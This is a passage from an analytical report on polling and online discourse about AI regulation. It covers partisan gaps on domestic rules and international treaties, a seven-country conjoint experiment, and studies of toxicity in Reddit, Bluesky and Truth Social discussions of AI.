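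Given that choice, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to see limited regulation as the bigger risk, by 48 to 42 per cent. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a "clear partisan difference" in a survey taken a month later, in April. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats, although more Republicans wanted stricter rules than opposed them. The Politico poll in September also found Trump's voters especially keen to keep the lead.

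Two of these three polls suggest that mentioning China widens the gap. The third had a complicated question that almost a quarter of respondents could not answer. Arguments about China are probably the most likely to reduce Republican voters' support for safety rules, and they have nothing to do with vaccines or climate.

### Who answered

Sponsors choose the sample as well as the wording. AIPI recruited respondents through opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, and weighted the results to match the electorate. This method can work well, but a comparison with Pew gives reason for caution. AIPI calls age the widest split in its study. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 41 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

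In Pew's randomly recruited panel less than two weeks later, the figures were 55 per cent for adults under 30 and 59 per cent for those aged 65 and over. Differences in questions, age bands and populations may explain some of the discrepancy, but the 32-point gap between young and old in the earlier survey is hard to reconcile with Pew's 4-point gap. AIPI's identical figures for the two parties come from the same panel as the 32-point gap, so a pollster with a random sample would need to confirm them before they are treated as exact.

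Polls by a progressive project, two universities and a group that favours regulation have all found that more than half of Republicans support more or stricter AI rules. *Trump and AI*, a poll taken just after the president's hoax posts, found a 7-point gap on whether safety should come first.

In a national Reuters/Ipsos poll in October, most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and wanted the government to write new regulations (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). That month, 64 per cent of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew's February figure on the pace of AI was 63 per cent.

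National totals show that the rules are popular with both parties, but they only limit how far apart the parties can be. Suppose Republicans are 30 per cent of adults and account for all of the 9 per cent who opposed the independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll. Three in ten Republicans would then be opposed, which is well short of a majority but would still allow a 30-point gap in opposition between the parties.

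### Whether the parties are moving apart

The clearest evidence that the parties are moving apart is on trust in companies. Gottfried and colleagues report that in 2024, 60 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the figures were 53 per cent for Republicans and 65 per cent for Democrats. The gap grew from 1 point to 12 between the two Pew surveys, which used the same wording. Reputation scores in the Axios Harris Poll moved in the same direction over the same two years.

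Concern about AI has shifted in a similar way, falling slightly among Republicans and rising among Democrats. Together, these trends suggest that suspicion of AI and its makers is becoming concentrated in the Democratic Party. This partisan form of anti-corporate populism can be explained without the pandemic.

The figures on confidence in government fit the forecast of inherited hostility even less well. If Republicans had carried a settled distrust of federal regulators over from the pandemic to AI, that distrust should have survived a change of president, but it fell by 9 points. A defender of the forecast could reply that people learned during the pandemic to distrust particular officials and global bodies, and that Republicans would oppose an AI agency as soon as Democrats ran it. That reply has some support, because 70 per cent of Republicans lacked confidence in 2024, when a Democrat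 was president.

Support for the rules themselves has not diverged in this way so far. Hatz and colleagues found that the partisan gap on regulation among the local officials they surveyed halved between 2022 and 2023. Navigator found that the share of all Americans wanting more regulation rose by 6 points between December 2025 and October 2026, to 66 per cent, while only 12 per cent wanted less. If Republican support had fallen sharply over those ten months, support among other Americans would have had to rise by even more.

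The gap between the parties was 24 points in Annenberg's early spring survey and 13 in Navigator's October survey, but the questions differ too much to show that the parties are converging. Only a repeated question can show a trend, and the repeated questions with results by party concern feelings about AI, the government and the companies.

### Claims that attitudes are sorting by party

In July 2026 the psychology news site PsyPost reported that public attitudes to AI were "becoming polarized along standard partisan lines". The article, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), described *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues.

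*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) asked people who would win and lose economically from AI, including whether it would assist or replace workers and whether prices would fall. It then used latent class analysis, which groups people by the overall pattern of their answers, and identified four groups. Complementers think AI will help workers, Substituters think it will replace them, Skeptics doubt that it will have the promised effects, and Uncertains do not know. Group membership helped predict policy preferences and voting.

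YouGov carried out the survey in November 2023, according to Magistro; the news report omits the date. A single survey can show that beliefs line up with party, but not that they are becoming more aligned. This one also took place before Trump returned to office and made AI a centre of his economic policy. In Pew's 2023 figures, Republicans were still the more worried party by 13 points. The alignment may have changed by 2026.

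Substituters also favour a mix of policies that doesn't fit neatly into any party's platform. They were more likely to support taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI, which sound left-wing, but also restrictions on immigration, which do not. A politician on the left or the right could campaign on that combination.

A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults, taken from 7 to 16 October 2025, appears to contradict the claim of partisan sorting. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) call AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue" in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*. Nearly equal shares of Democrats (48.7 per cent) and Republicans (47.0 per cent) chose the top two categories of risk to society. According to the summary, 84.2 per cent of Republicans and 74.1 per cent of Democrats expect AI to be at least somewhat beneficial to society. But the tables show the parties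 level, at 75.6 and 75.5 per cent. The 84.2 looks like a copying error from the line about risks.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. The Wisconsin survey measured how risky respondents thought AI was, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about what to do and who will pay. Democrats and Republicans in the same survey differed more on federal funding for AI research, which 54 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans supported. The survey contained no question about safety rules, so the worry both parties shared is not evidence that both support regulation.

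Partisan sorting has gone furthest on jobs. In Annenberg's survey, 50 per cent of employed Democrats and 32 per cent of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some hours to AI. Part of this gap could reflect the work they do. *The Politics of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study, found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use AI frequently in early 2026 (30.1 against 25 per cent), but that education accounted for the difference. Education and occupation did not, however, account for the difference in fear of losing work.

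Party itself seems to affect how people see the threat to jobs. This is the kind of partisan sorting this report looks for, but it concerns wages and employment. Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities before release does not protect a worker who expects to be replaced, so the divide over jobs need not carry over to safety rules. It would carry over if politicians put both issues into one bill, as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez did with data centres, product reviews and public ownership.

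### How much voters care

*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of registered voters in a May Fox News poll said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In Navigator's August survey, only 11 per cent of Americans put AI among the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. People readily call a subject urgent when it is the only one in the question, but to put it on a short list they have to leave another issue out.

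People probably don't hold firm opinions on a subject they give such low priority, which helps explain why small changes in question wording move their answers so much. Their opinions could also shift quickly if party leaders gave clear and opposing instructions. Many respondents have probably never had to defend their view of AI testing to someone who disagreed.

The share who put AI in their top five issues rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 16 per cent in September 2026 and 21 per cent in October. That was level with crime and taxes, though far behind inflation and the cost of living at 61 per cent. No other issue that Navigator tested grew as much during the year. Yet 61 per cent of Republicans still wanted more regulation by then, which suggests that greater attention alone is not enough to turn AI rules into a party dispute.

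Navigator let voters pick up to three bodies they trusted to regulate AI, and 48 per cent chose independent experts from outside both government and the industry. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration came second with 33 per cent, and 21 per cent chose AI companies. Experts came first even though public health experts had become targets of abuse during the pandemic. The word "independent" probably helped, but opponents of any real panel of experts would be quick to dispute that it was independent.

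## What surveys show about international AI treaties

The partisan gap over domestic AI rules ranges from zero to 24 points, depending on the survey question. Anti-internationalist populism seems to have shaped hostility towards international organisations in climate posts. If it also shapes opinion on AI, treaties should divide Americans more than domestic rules do.

American polls have found both agreement and division between the parties on international AI rules. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a University of Maryland survey from July and August 2025, found that 75 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats wanted a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire without human control. Fox News (2026) asked voters in May 2026 whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act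 independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently.

### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, directly tested the choice between national and international rules. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

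One survey used a conjoint experiment to measure how much each feature of a proposal for regulating AI affected people's choices. Each respondent chose between two invented proposals, which varied at random in their aim (people's safety or technological innovation), who wrote the rules (governments or technology firms) and their level (national or international).

Each respondent made nine choices between proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, which gave the researchers 256,302 proposals to compare. One choice is weak evidence of a preference for international rules, because someone who picks an international safety proposal over a national innovation proposal may care only about safety. Across the full set, however, the international proposals had the same mix of aims and authors as the national ones, so if people chose them more often, it was because they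 were international.

Across all seven countries combined, a proposal's chance of selection rose by 2.9 percentage points if it was international and by 12.5 points if it aimed at safety. Results varied a good deal between countries.

| Country | Effect of international rather than national level | Effect of safety rather than innovation |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | +7.0 points | +14.2 points |
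| India | +5.4 points | +3.0 points |
| Brazil | +4.6 points | +9.3 points |
| Germany | +4.2 points | +21.0 points |
| United Kingdom | +3.4 points | +22.2 points |
| United States | +0.4 points | +16.8 points |
| China | −4.0 points | +1.3 points |

These figures understate how often people chose one level over the other, because both proposals had the same level in about 43 per cent of pairs. When the levels differed, the pooled results imply that people chose the international proposal about 53 per cent of the time. Americans chose it 50 per cent of the time, and Chinese respondents about 46 per cent.

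The margin of error for the American result runs from about −0.9 to +1.7 points, which is narrow enough to show that the average American preference is very small, if it exists at all. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to accept international rules because their countries have more to lose, as studies of trade and environmental policy have found. The sample includes only two such countries, so this explanation is a reasonable guess.

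The proposals were also fairly mild. The survey described the international option as rules "agreed internationally by many countries" and didn't mention inspectors, the United Nations or limits on what Congress could decide. A treaty with those features might put off people who don't object to the general idea.

### What the American average may hide

An average effect close to zero can mean that hardly anyone cares whether rules are national or international, or that two groups care a great deal and want opposite things. For example, if making a proposal international made it 10 points more attractive to Democrats and 10 points less attractive to Republicans, and the groups were equal in size, the average effect would be zero.

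In the Fox News survey, voters overall split almost evenly, with 51 per cent for coordination and 49 per cent for acting independently, but the parties leaned in opposite directions. The experiment therefore does not show that Americans agree about international rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg measured left-right ideology with three economic questions, on income equality, public ownership and whether governments should provide for everyone. They did not ask which party people supported. They measured internationalism by asking whether the respondent's country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its sovereignty. Ideology made little difference to which proposals people chose. Internationalists clearly preferred international rules, while people who scored low on internationalism had practically no preference.

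Both results fit the anti-internationalist explanation that people reject treaties because they distrust international authority, not because they want lower taxes or a smaller state. A conservative who dislikes regulation but trusts international cooperation may accept an AI treaty, while a socialist who wants to protect national sovereignty may reject it.

Treaties would become a partisan issue, though, only if people's views of international authority also lined up with party. Across the seven countries, internationalism (such as support for sharing sovereignty) was almost unrelated to economic ideology (such as views on income equality), with a correlation of −0.07. In a country where internationalism was also almost unrelated to party, a dispute over an AI treaty would divide supporters of the same party.

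The United States may not be such a country. The study gives results by ideology and internationalism only for the seven countries combined, and a pattern that includes Chinese and Indian respondents may not hold for Americans. American parties also differ over immigration, religion and national identity, which the scale's three economic questions leave out, so a Trump voter who wants the government to provide for everyone could count as left-wing or centrist.

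Two other results fit the anti-internationalist explanation less well. People who put sovereignty first did not favour national rules, although the explanation implies that they would see international ones as a threat and prefer national ones. And "elite" respondents, meaning people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, were not significantly keener on international rules than people with none of these, even though populists describe global governance as a project that elites impose on everyone else. The two groups differed more on safety, which elites were less inclined to put ahead of innovation. This comparison was exploratory and again covers all seven countries.

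### Germany and Britain

In both European countries people preferred international rules, and the model that combines safety, government authority and an international level did well. Lundgren and Tallberg say this model closely resembles the European Union's AI law. But the preference was modest. When choosing between an international and a national proposal, Germans picked the international one about 54% of the time and Britons about 53%.

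The experiment cannot show whether that minority consists of nationalist voters. Marks and colleagues found that the split over international authority in Europe is closely tied to education, but only 3 per cent of the British sample had a low level of education. To correct for this, the survey company gave some respondents about 16 times the weight of an average one, which made the margin of error for the British estimate about twice as wide as for the German one.

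A study that asked Europeans which party they support could settle whether there is a partisan division behind the modest average. The anti-internationalist explanation predicts this kind of division, with supporters of nationalist parties strongly favouring national AI rules and other voters favouring international ones. So far, the European evidence shows only that international rules have more support in Germany and Britain than in the United States.

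### A weapons treaty and a question about coordination

The Maryland researchers use an unusual method called a public consultation survey. They brief respondents on a proposal and present the best arguments on both sides before asking for a decision. Experts from each side review the text beforehand.

In the Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents judged five arguments for and five against a domestic rule requiring tests of AI programs that make important decisions about people. Seventy-three per cent of Republicans found it convincing that the rule would give federal bureaucrats too much power, yet 84 per cent of Republicans went on to support it. Most respondents evidently saw merit in both sides before choosing.

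They reacted similarly to the weapons treaty. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against it convincing, including the argument that the United States would restrict itself while its enemies did not. Between 74 and 81 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end 74 per cent supported the treaty, as did 71 per cent of people in the most Republican states. A UN agency would have monitored and enforced the ban, so three-quarters of Republicans accepted a role for the UN, one of the main targets of anti-internationalist anger.

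Fox News gave its 1,002 registered voters no such briefing, which probably explains part of the contrast. People who have just read about a weapon that might get out of control can draw on more than their party's usual attitude to foreigners and treaties. But the briefing does not always remove partisan gaps. The Maryland researchers used the same method in 2024 and found gaps of up to 14 points on domestic AI rules. Voters in a real campaign do not receive balanced briefings, so the Maryland figure is a better guide to what people might accept after careful thought than to how they would react to a treaty in the news.

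The form of the question probably matters at least as much. Respondents to the Maryland survey could support the treaty without rejecting anything else, while the Fox News poll made voters choose between two options that many of them may have liked. In the seven-country experiment, even the less popular kinds of regulation received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. An American who supports both national and international rules would count towards the majority in the Maryland survey but could choose either option in the Fox News poll. The conjoint experiment also forced a choice between levels, and it produced almost the same even split among Americans.

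The subject of the treaty is a less promising explanation. In the pooled experiment, the preference for international rules was stronger for warfare (5.0 points) than for the workplace (2.2) or policing (1.6), as might be expected, since autonomous weapons frighten people and concern more than one country. But Americans showed no significant preference even on warfare, and Maryland's 2024 survey found wide support among Republicans for an international agency unrelated to weapons.

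A specific agreement may also be easier to support than a general principle. The weapons treaty had a clear purpose and would have bound other countries as well. "Coordinating with other countries" could mean anything from sharing test results with Britain to taking instructions from the United Nations, so a Republican may imagine foreign officials overruling Congress while a Democrat may imagine cooperation among allies. "Acting independently" also sounds like something an "America First" supporter should favour.

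The two surveys also differ in sampling and timing. Maryland recruited 1,202 adults from panels of volunteers, while Fox News drew its sample at random from a national list of voters. The surveys were nine months apart, and AI became more prominent in politics in that time. To separate these explanations, a pollster would need to ask people in one sample, at random, about either the treaty or the general principle, with or without the briefing.

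### Domestic and international measures in the same survey

Comparing measures within one survey avoids many of these problems, because the method, date and sample are the same. The best example is a February 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters by Maryland's researchers. *Large bipartisan majorities favor government regulation of AI*, by Kull, Lewitus and Thomas, reports support for two new agencies. One was a federal agency that would enforce AI regulations and oversee development. The other was international, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and would set standards for large-scale AI and inspect developers for compliance.

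| Survey | Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kull and colleagues, 2024 | Federal AI agency | 81% | 68% | 13 points |
| Kull and colleagues, 2024 | International AI agency with inspections | 84% | 71% | 13 points |
| Kull and colleagues, 2024 | Tests before use for AI that makes important decisions | 88% | 76% | 12 points |
| Kull and colleagues, 2024 | Treaty banning autonomous weapons | 85% | 77% | 8 points |
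| Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | Tests before use for AI that makes important decisions | 81% | 84% | 3 points, Republicans higher |
| Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | Treaty banning autonomous weapons | 77% | 75% | 2 points |
| Fox News, 2026 | Puts protecting the public before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| Fox News, 2026 | Coordinates with other countries | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 points |

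The partisan gap was 13 points for both agencies, and Republicans supported the international one slightly more. This is the strongest evidence against the forecast that treaties will divide the parties more than domestic rules. The international agency could carry out inspections, which ought to provoke people who worry about national sovereignty. Respondents had also read the objection that international agencies may abuse their power, and Kull and colleagues report that majorities found it convincing.

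The comparison is still not a fair test, because the two agencies had somewhat different tasks and a person who has just approved one may approve the other to be consistent. The survey also took place while Joe Biden was president, before Peter Thiel's lectures on world government and Trump's attacks on AI warnings. In 2024, OpenAI and the UN secretary-general were among those proposing such an agency.

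The 2025 survey contains a slight sign that Republicans had begun to treat domestic tests and the weapons treaty differently. Their support for the tests was 8 points higher than in 2024, while their support for the treaty was 2 points lower. Among Democrats, support for the tests and the treaty fell by similar amounts, 7 and 8 points. The return of a Republican president may have made Republicans more comfortable with rules that their own side would enforce, which would not increase their support for a treaty under a UN agency. But the changes may instead reflect a difference in samples, because the 2024 survey covered registered voters and the 2025 survey covered all adults.

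The Fox News poll supports the forecast more clearly. The same voters differed by 6 points on whether to put the public or innovation first, and by about 20 points on coordination with other countries. Both questions forced a choice, so question format cannot explain the larger gap on coordination.

Part of the difference is arithmetical, because percentage gaps between the parties shrink when nearly everyone agrees. Comparing odds, the number of people who choose an option divided by the number who reject it, is fairer. Democrats' odds of putting the public first were about 1.5 times Republicans', and their odds of choosing coordination were about 2.25 times as high. The second figure is rough because Fox News reports only that "6 in 10" in each party took the party's majority side, but the international question probably did divide the parties more.

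These results can be reconciled if Republicans dislike the general idea of coordination more than particular agreements. Similarly, they support domestic regulation in general less than they support a specific test. If so, a treaty's supporters would do better to talk about weapons or inspections than about global governance, and its opponents would do better to talk about sovereignty.

### Falling behind China

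Competition with China affects opinion on AI treaties differently from distrust of global bodies. Voters who don't object to the United Nations may still oppose a treaty if they think it would let China overtake the United States. A treaty that holds China back may also appeal to voters who despise the United Nations.

Americans favour caution by a wide margin when a question does not spell out its drawbacks. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in all groups chose caution. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 47 per cent of adults wanted American AI companies to slow down, and another 30 per cent wanted a halt until safety evaluations were done.

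Support for caution falls when the question mentions a downside. In the Politico poll that month, 63 per cent thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split over slowing down if it meant falling behind. Goddard's summary gives no percentages for Trump's voters or for Democrats, so it does not show how large the divide between them was.

Most people do not seem to regard the AI race with China as the government's main task. In the AP-NORC survey published in October, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, Associated Press). But respondents rated each aim separately, so the people who care most about China may also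 care about human control.

Polls that ask only about an American slowdown probably underestimate support for a joint slowdown, because a treaty could bind China too. Voters who want faster progress or expect China to cheat would still object.

Beliefs about which country leads in AI could raise or lower support for a treaty. More than a third of Americans thought that China, rather than the United States, led the world in AI, according to a Pew survey described in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026). Some of them may want the United States to race harder, while others may welcome an agreement that stops China from extending its lead. People who think the United States is ahead worry that a treaty would give up that advantage.

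Trust is probably the harder problem. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Public First poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries. Most now saw China as ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China was still less trusted. Inspections are the usual remedy for distrust, but they would have to apply to both sides, and a voter who is reassured by inspections of Chinese data centres might be alarmed by inspections of American ones.

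Pollsters could test whether rivalry with China and concern for sovereignty affect Republican support by describing a limit on computing power to three randomly assigned groups. The first would hear that the United States would adopt it alone, the second that China would adopt it too, and the third that inspectors would also check both countries. If Republican support were higher in the second group than in the first, and lower in the third than in the second, both concerns would affect support, and the size of each difference would show which had the stronger effect.

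### Bans on superintelligence

Polls in the autumn of 2026 also found support for stopping development of the most advanced AI. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports a survey on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a separate study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

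National support of 68 per cent is possible without a majority in both parties. But if three in ten voters were Republicans, almost all the others would have to support the bill to reach that figure without them. Many Republicans therefore probably supported it, though perhaps not most.

Both results concern American law and American companies. Most supporters of a ban believe it would work only if it applied worldwide, since a company in another country could otherwise build the system. Voters who back a national ban have not necessarily agreed to foreign inspectors, and some may expect the United States to enforce the ban on others without accepting oversight itself.

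### The American government's position

The US government opposes both a ban on autonomous weapons and broad international regulation of AI. The White House released its AI Action Plan shortly before the Maryland survey appeared in August 2025. According to the Program for Public Consultation, the plan opposes government regulation on the grounds that it would stop the United States from becoming the dominant power in AI. Trump similarly opposed global rules in his speech to Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2026.

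Opposition to the weapons treaty extends beyond Trump. The Defense Department began developing autonomous weapons under its Replicator programme in 2023, during Biden's presidency. The Program for Public Consultation reports that more than a hundred countries support a ban, but Russia, the United Kingdom, India, South Korea and Israel do not. Neither party's leaders had championed the treaty, so Republicans and Democrats had no strong cue to disagree about it, which may help explain why the gap between them was only 2 points.

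Lundgren and Tallberg argue that the American approach, which favours innovation, private firms and national rules, is the least consistent with what the public wants, including the American public. Their figures support this for safety and, to a smaller extent, for government authority, but not for international rules. By the study's estimates, an American would choose a national proposal with a safety aim and government authority 59.6 per cent of the time, and the international version 60.0 per cent of the time. A president who rejected global regulation but imposed strict national tests would therefore satisfy the average American respondent almost as well as one who backed international rules.

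Rejecting global regulation does not rule out a deal with one country. In July 2026 Seth reported that technology was high on the agenda for a planned September summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. People would react differently to such a deal than to a United Nations treaty. The proposer's party mattered a great deal in Flores and colleagues' pandemic experiments, so Republicans who prefer to act independently might accept limits on AI that Trump negotiated with Xi, while some Democrats who favour coordination might oppose them.

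## Hostility in online discussion of AI

Reddit users are mostly civil about AI outside the communities dedicated to arguing about it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 931,640 posts made in 25 Reddit communities between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. In the 21 communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 30.0 per cent of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4 per cent in four large communities for general AI discussion, such as r/ChatGPT.

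The two kinds of community also differed in whom or what users attacked.

| Type of community | Toxic posts | Main target of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 29.1% | People who support or use AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 24.7% | Both sides about equally (39.0% and 41.2%) |
| General AI | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

These camps are for and against AI, and many of their quarrels are about art. One community, r/DefendingAIArt, supplied 94 per cent of the pro-AI posts, and the larger anti-AI communities include r/ArtistHate and r/Ai_art_is_not_art. Republican and Democratic illustrators who resent image generators would be on the same side. Zhang and colleagues did not record anyone's party, and their list of targets has no category for Democrats, Republicans or supporters of AI regulation.

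AI safety also makes up little of the material. r/AIDangers, the community closest to the subject, accounts for 1,467 of the 64,776 posts analysed from 21 communities. The study shows that people can become hostile over AI without political parties telling them to, but it can't show how they would treat each other in a dispute over testing rules.

The sixfold difference in toxicity partly reflects how the researchers chose the communities, since people who join a group called r/FuckAI are inclined to be hostile. Measurement error is a less likely explanation. A language model labelled the posts using the same definition of toxicity as the climate study, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on 766 posts. It missed 24 of the 112 posts they considered toxic and wrongly flagged 32 of the other 654. However, the researchers analysed only titles and opening posts, and much of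 the arguing on Reddit happens in the comments, so the study probably missed a lot of direct abuse.

The finding that AI's opponents mainly attack people depends on the three largest anti-AI communities. Attacks on AI's supporters outnumbered attacks on AI systems and companies in only seven of the thirteen anti-AI communities that had enough toxic posts to compare. In r/clankers, named after a slur for robots, 84 per cent of toxic posts attacked AI systems.

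Toxicity rates hardly changed around major AI events. In March 2025 OpenAI released an image generator that people used to imitate the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, and the number of posts in the 21 communities rose by 141 per cent, but the share of toxic posts stayed between 28 and 32 per cent from February to April. That share had risen from 24 per cent in 2023 to 30 per cent in 2024, then levelled off. The number of analysed posts grew from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026, so the number of toxic posts rose far more than their share did.

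During the pandemic, by contrast, climate posts that mentioned COVID-19 became more toxic around political events such as the 2020 election campaign. But the AI events that Zhang and colleagues tracked were product launches and artists' lawsuits, not new laws, treaty proposals or presidential statements, and their data end three months before Trump called AI warnings a hoax.

### Bluesky and Truth Social

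Most users who discussed AI on Bluesky, a social network that many people joined after leaving Twitter, did not take a clear side between December 2024 and May 2025. Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues (2025), in *Politics and Polarization on Bluesky*, studied ten political topics over that period. For each topic, a language model read up to ten posts that a user had written or shared and labelled the user as for, against or neutral. On AI, 72 per cent were neutral, compared with only 17 per cent on the Trump administration. Of the other users who discussed AI, 27 per cent of the total took one side and 2 per cent the other. Salloum and colleagues conclude that polarization over AI was notably low.

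The model may have labelled too many posts as neutral. The researchers only spot-checked its labels, and found that it often labelled posts containing simple headlines as neutral. Someone who shares alarming news about AI every day without comment could therefore count as neutral.

A second measure, which grouped users by whose posts they shared, gave a very different result. It split the AI discussion into two clusters with an average separation score of 0.94 out of 1, the highest of any topic. Yet most users in both clusters were neutral, 93 per cent in one and at least 70 per cent in the other. The clusters may simply be different social circles, such as programmers and artists, that seldom share each other's posts.

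Bluesky is also a poor place to look for a partisan divide, because 82 per cent of users in the Trump discussion opposed his administration and about 1 per cent supported it. Salloum and colleagues found that a user's position on one topic was a poor predictor of their position on another, but this is weak evidence against sorting, because opinion of Trump cannot predict much else when almost everyone opposes him. The study also measured positions and sharing rather than insults, so low polarization here does not mean low hostility.

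In *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, Brooks and Dupuis (2025) added posts from Truth Social, the network Trump founded, to compare left and right. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to extract about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each platform. On 30 subjects that both sides discussed, the model identified 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement. Brooks and Dupuis conclude that there was some polarization over AI, but it was mild compared with more established political issues.

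This project was exploratory, and its results are weak evidence. The researchers started with about 500,000 posts from Bluesky but only 70,000 from Truth Social, and say they are less confident in the Truth Social results. GPT-5 sometimes took a joke literally and reported the opposite of what the writer meant.

A reader also challenged the figures on sentiment. The text says that 64 per cent of Bluesky claims were "very negative" about AI, compared with 15 per cent on Truth Social. The reader pointed out that the accompanying graph seemed to put 64 per cent of Bluesky claims in the "somewhat negative" category and only 15 per cent in "very negative", which would mean Truth Social had more very negative claims. One author agreed that this was worth raising and asked the other to check it. Until this is resolved, the figures do not show which platform was harsher. The authors are more confident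 that almost nobody on Bluesky praised AI. These results measure attitudes to AI, not hostility towards the people who use it.

Even a better sample from Truth Social could not represent the American right. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (Wang, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2026) compared Truth Social with three conservative Reddit communities in 2022. Truth Social users wrote more about grievances and leaders, while Reddit users wrote more about policy and were more toxic. In the main Truth Social dataset, 2,695 people wrote 476,119 posts, an average of 177 each. In r/Conservative, 65,917 people wrote a similar number of posts, an average of fewer than eight each. A few hundred very active people could therefore determine what the right appears to think about AI on Truth Social.

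### The missing study

No published study of X or YouTube appears to measure party affiliation, toxicity and opinion on AI regulation together. The same is probably true of Facebook, where outside researchers have less access to posts.

Several studies cover part of the question. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) reports that 21.4 per cent of right-leaning posts, 18.9 per cent of left-leaning posts and 4.0 per cent of neutral posts were toxic. Right-leaning posts were more toxic than left-leaning posts on most campaign issues, but the difference was fairly small on climate change. These figures concern issues that the parties already dispute. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) also covers partisan hostility in general.

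Other studies of AI discussion did not measure party. *Cross-Platform Framing of AI Ethics* (2025) analyses the sentiment and topics of 300 posts each from Twitter and Reddit. *Why They Disagree* (2025) examines conclusions that speakers reached about the risks of AI. On whether AI threatens human existence, 106 conclusions were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and only 16 neutral, which made it the most polarized topic in the collection. On jobs, optimistic conclusions outnumbered pessimistic ones by 66 to 36. People who discuss AI in public are therefore already divided over the danger that AI safety rules are meant to prevent, but their disagreement need not be hostile and may have nothing to do with party.

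### Repeating the climate study with AI posts

The design that Narimanzadeh and colleagues used for climate could fill much of this gap, with a few comparisons added that the original lacked.

The researchers would begin by collecting posts about AI regulation, keeping those about domestic rules separate from those about treaties. Keywords alone would miss too many relevant posts. When Zhang and colleagues searched for terms such as "AI slop" and "luddite", their strict search kept only 30 per cent of a sample from the communities devoted to the conflict, because people often relied on context, jokes or images. It would be better to search broadly, have people label several thousand posts by hand, and train a classifier to find the rest.

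The choice of platform could also affect the answer. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) finds clear partisan differences in toxicity on Twitter but very small ones on Reddit. A study that used only Reddit might miss a partisan divide, so the researchers should include X (formerly Twitter) if they can get the data.

Next, they would label each post that mentioned COVID-19 or vaccines, climate, or international bodies. These labels need more care than they did in the original study, because AI has its own connections with all three subjects:

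- A post about a pandemic may be warning that AI could help someone design a virus.
- A post about climate may be complaining about the electricity that data centres use.
- A post about Bill Gates, whom the original study listed with the international bodies, may be about Microsoft, the company he co-founded.

None of these posts links the AI debate to an earlier dispute. The label should cover posts that do, such as a claim that the people behind lockdowns now want to control AI.

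The researchers would then score every post for toxicity. They would need a new classifier because Google's Perspective, which the original study used, will shut down on 31 December 2026 (Jigsaw, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes Perspective as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. The researchers should also run the new classifier on a sample of the old climate tweets so that the AI and climate results are comparable.

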